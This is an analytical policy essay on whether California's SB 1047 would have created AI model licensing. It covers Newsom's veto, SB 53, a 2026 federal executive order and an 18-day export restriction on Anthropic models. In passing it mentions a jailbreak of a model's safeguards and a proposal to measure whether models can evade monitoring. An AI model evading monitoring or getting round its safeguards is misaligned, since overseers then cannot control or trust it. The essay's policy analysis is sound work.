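This still differs from requiring approval before release. Suppose the Attorney General believes the $150 million model is too dangerous. Under a licensing law, the state could refuse permission, and the company would have to wait or appeal. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have to go to court with evidence, and the company could release the model unless a judge stopped it. The Attorney General might not learn of the release in time, because the company could send its signed statement afterward.

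The agency could have controlled releases more indirectly through the annual audits, for which it could make binding rules. In the second Cognitive Revolution debate, Ball suggested how it might abuse that power. It could require auditors to examine how people use a model, but the developer of an open model couldn't show them this, because it doesn't see what happens to downloaded copies. Without an audit, the developer would be breaking the law, and the Attorney General could seek an injunction.

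Ball admitted that he hadn't worked this out in detail. Calvin had described the audit rules as fairly narrow, meant to ensure fair audits and not to dictate how companies build models. The bill also didn't make release depend on a good audit report. But of the ways Ball proposed that an official's rule could block a release, this one has the most specific basis in the final text.

### The prediction that remains

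The strongest remaining form of the objection is a prediction that, although the bill contained no license, its institutions would have grown until developers needed their approval. Ball made this argument in Hyperdimensional, writing that "regulation does not spin out of control on day one."

The prediction is about what later officials and legislators would do, so the bill's wording can't refute it. But the story about schools doesn't support it much either, because it is about as easy to imagine an office that issues routine memos for twenty years. Ball described a similar possibility in August.

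Better evidence would come from state and federal offices that started with similar powers, collecting reports and publishing non-binding guidance. A researcher could count how many of them could approve or block products twenty years later. The count would have to include obscure offices, because people who warn about regulators expanding their power tend to cite the ones that did. It would also matter whether an office stretched its existing powers or gained new ones through legislation, because legislators would have to vote separately on a new law.

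The researcher would also need to look at industries without such an office, since they might have ended up with licensing anyway. Calvin and Mowshowitz both argued that if California passed nothing, a later crisis would probably lead to much harsher rules, and Calvin cited the Patriot Act as an example. Ball agreed that this was the major risk of waiting.

The bill's history offers a little evidence for both sides. Between April and July, before the Division existed, legislators turned its advisory role on thresholds into a binding power. Six weeks later they removed the Division from the bill and set minimum costs that no regulator could lower.

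## The veto, and later AI rules as test cases

Newsom (2024) never mentioned licenses, permits or official approval in his message vetoing SB 1047. The closest he came was to describe the Board of Frontier Models as a body that would "oversee the development of these models", and he didn't object to that.

His main complaint was that the bill selected models by computing power and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, but ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules to be based on evidence and to keep pace with the technology.

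Newsom agreed with much of the bill's purpose. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, that bad actors must face enforceable consequences, and that California might need to act alone if Congress did not. His silence on the licensing objection doesn't refute it, since he may have accepted it privately, but the veto isn't evidence for it either.

Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of large corporations. In a press release on the California State Senate's website, Nathan Calvin called it "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public’s safety". Mowshowitz answered the veto message line by line and pointed out that the safeguards it described mostly consisted of having a safety policy, disclosing it to the state and following it.

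Newsom's point about where a model is used makes sense for software that screens job applicants or controls a power plant. It fits biological weapons less well, because someone who wants help with one can use an ordinary chatbot, and the danger then depends on what the model can do. His point about size has held up better.

### Would the bill have covered the models of 2026?

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov noted that this did not rule out Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models having used more. SB 1047 might therefore still have covered those two, but it would have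 missed most of the others.

The state's power to change the compute threshold starting in 2027 would not have helped much, because the $100 million minimum cost would still have exempted these smaller training runs. As computing became cheaper, the minimum cost would have exempted more models.

The February text would have done better on this point, because its similar-performance clause would probably have covered many of the efficient models of 2026. But that clause was also vague, so developers might have asked an official whether it covered their models.

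Newsom's objection and the licensing objection therefore call for opposite changes. A company can easily check its model against a fixed number without asking anyone, but the number goes out of date. A rule based on capability can stay current, but somebody has to judge capability, and the rule comes closer to a license if that person is an official.

Anthropic has proposed both approaches. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that since June it had recommended a lower but still fixed threshold of 10^25 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that, for the separate question of how fast laboratories should advance, Kaplan proposed looking at what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building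 new systems. Independent evaluators with access to the laboratories would take part.

### What California passed instead

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.

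SB 53 left out most of what critics had attacked in SB 1047. It has no Board of Frontier Models, no shutdown requirement, no mandatory audit and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Companies don't need approval before they train or release a model. The Department of Technology can recommend changes to the law's definitions, but only the Legislature can make them. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 1 percent of the cost of the $150 million training run in the earlier example, so it is unlikely to make a company seek official approval before a release.

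Anthropic had supported SB 53 and called its 10^26 threshold a starting point. By December, near the end of the law's first year, McCandlish was warning that the threshold alone could miss capable models. IT之家 reported his remark that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an interview from June 2026, Ball described SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois as "very well sculpted". He was pleased that their transparency rules used nearly the same wording, because this spared companies a patchwork of requirements. He also said the cyber and biological dangers these laws address were "clearly not fake anymore". His praise is consistent with his objections to SB 1047, since SB 53 omitted the certification, the regulator and the liability standard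 he had objected to.

In Ball's 2024 story, teachers' unions use a frontier AI regulator to protect jobs. In the 2026 interview, he complained about an Illinois law that reserves mental health services for human providers, which he compared to occupational licensing. If he is right about the law's purpose, legislators protected a profession from AI by passing a separate law, without needing a frontier AI regulator.

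### A federal order that disclaimed licensing

In 2026, the federal government took the steps that most resembled licensing. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, officials must create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

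The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they released it to other trusted partners, and the government would help choose those partners. Tech Policy Press reported that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Unlike Wiener's denials of licensing, which he made in letters, this one is part of the order itself. But it only governs how to read section 3 and doesn't take away powers that officials hold under other laws.

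Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the department relied on national security export controls, and that the directive covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic concluded that it had to disable both models for everyone.

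Ball (2026), in *Leviathan Waking*, stressed that much was unclear about what had led to this. In Ball's account, officials learned of a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model. Anthropic didn't, so the government imposed the controls. Because the company couldn't verify which of its users were foreign nationals, the restriction on foreigners also shut out Americans.

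Ball said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that the official explanation then changed. At first officials complained that they couldn't reach Anthropic's chief executive quickly enough. Then they stressed the jailbreak, and days later they objected that Anthropic had given Mythos to a company with Chinese links, which turned out to be South Korea's SK Telecom. Ball suspected a mixture of real security concern, inexperience with frontier AI and political hostility to Anthropic, but couldn't say how much each mattered.

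The ban lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department lifted it on June 30 after a review of the national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

On June 26, before the ban ended, Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the supposedly voluntary order had created "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". As evidence, he cited the withdrawal of Fable and an apparent government request that OpenAI limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of US companies. He added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get licensed.

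Ball had a personal stake in this. While working on AI policy at the White House in 2025, he was the main staff author of the administration's AI Action Plan. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a team working on frontier AI policy. OpenAI had objected to SB 1047 and was now one of the two companies affected. Ball said he would keep an independent public voice.

This section compares the two California and federal texts with the two restrictions, using the earlier test of whose approval a developer needs, before which act, and what happens without that approval.

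| Case | Whose approval | Before which act | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Nobody's | None | Not applicable |
| Executive Order 14409, as written | Nobody's | None; early access is voluntary | The developer can release the model anyway |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12–30 | Commerce Department | Giving a foreign national access | The developer breaks export control law |
| GPT-5.6, as Ball described it | Federal officials | Release beyond a small set of US companies | Unclear, but Fable had just shown one possibility |

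The Fable case comes close to formal licensing. Export control law often forbids an export unless the government permits it, and for 18 days Anthropic could not lawfully offer its models to foreigners without the government's consent. The main difference is that the restriction came after release, so Anthropic did not need approval to launch Fable.

The GPT-5.6 case better fits the definition of a de facto license. If Ball's account is right, OpenAI faced a request rather than a legal prohibition, but it had just seen the government force a competitor to switch off its best models. A company in that position might well treat a request as an order. OpenAI might also have had its own reasons for a limited release, and Ball wrote only that the request "appears" to have been the cause.

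Ball had less reason to blame the executive order. When the government acted against Fable, officials still had seven weeks to finish designing the voluntary program, whose framework was due August 1. The government's legal authority came from export controls that predated the order. The order may have made officials expect companies to consult them, which could explain some of their anger. Ball's analogy suggests this, since the drug company in it skips a voluntary safety check and then has its drug banned.

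By October, others were using similar language, including Conner (2026), who called the federal framework a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System" in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*. The administration hadn't published the framework more than two months after the deadline for designing it. Conner wrote that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether companies could also share their models with foreign governments.

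Some people wanted the federal government to have more power over releases. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argued that the order contained the basics of a workable system but should have been mandatory. Anthropic, after losing access to its own models, still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

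Those defenses make sense because a formal license has some advantages over an informal one. A licensing statute normally tells applicants what they must show and lets them appeal a refusal. A company that gives way to a phone call does so without getting either protection. Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, which had published a coalition letter against SB 1047, feared that the administration was targeting Anthropic. In the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he warned against a system that treats politically unfavored companies differently. Ball also wanted Congress involved and more of the process made public.

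The federal case supports SB 1047's critics on one point. Whether officials control releases depends on the powers they have, and an official denial of licensing doesn't settle it, so Wiener's assurances couldn't either. But under SB 1047, California's Attorney General would have needed to persuade a judge to stop a release, while the Commerce Department stopped Fable with what Ball described as 90 minutes' notice.

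The events also differ from Ball's 2024 prediction that an office with weak powers and too little to do would slowly make itself important. In 2026, busy senior officials reacted to a sudden alarm by using a strong power they already had. This is closer to Calvin and Mowshowitz's warning that, without a law, a crisis would bring harsher and less careful rules. In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball described an imaginary country that goes from "implausibly laissez-faire" to excessively strict within weeks.

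But it isn't clear that SB 1047 would have prevented this. A state law couldn't have stopped the Commerce Department from using its export powers, and SB 53 was already in force when the department acted. At most, SB 1047's audits might have given federal officials some independent evidence about Anthropic's safeguards before they decided.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball's alternative is to regulate the companies that build frontier AI and to have private experts check their work. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, summarized in *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, he argues that compute thresholds will age poorly and that the law should look at a company's characteristics instead of a model's size. The summary also lists transparency requirements and whistleblower protections among the few rules worth adopting early, because they would help in almost any future.

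Regulating companies rather than individual models would solve much of the problem with the size threshold. If a law covers Anthropic as a company, it doesn't matter whether a particular Claude model took 10^26 operations to train or a tenth of that. The law would also cover models that companies use internally before release, and Ball expects some of the most important decisions to involve that internal use. SB 53 partly takes this approach by considering revenue, but it still covers only developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold.

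Under a company threshold, a small firm with very efficient methods could build a dangerous model and escape the law. Such a threshold also does not by itself rule out licensing. Banks need official permission to operate, and the 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley framework would have treated AI developers similarly.

Ball wants private bodies to do the checking. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he began working seriously on private governance after the SB 1047 veto. In the Fable dispute, he said, independent experts could have tested the jailbreak and certified that Anthropic was following good safety practice. He argued that such testing matters because every model can be jailbroken to some extent, and the question is how badly. Illinois passed a bill in 2026 that requires audits of frontier AI companies, and Connecticut and Virginia authorized studies or pilot programs for independent verification.

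California's versions of this idea are SB 813 and AB 1405. As first proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General approve private organizations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defense in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enroll with the state.

Ball had worried in 2024 that the state could misuse SB 1047's audit rules to block open models, and private certification doesn't entirely remove that danger. Under the original SB 813, a developer could legally release a model without a certificate. But if the legal defense that came with certification became valuable enough, or insurers refused to cover uncertified companies, a sensible developer might not risk releasing a model without one. The certifier would then hold much of the power that critics feared SB 1047 would give the state, and the Attorney General would decide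 who could be a certifier.
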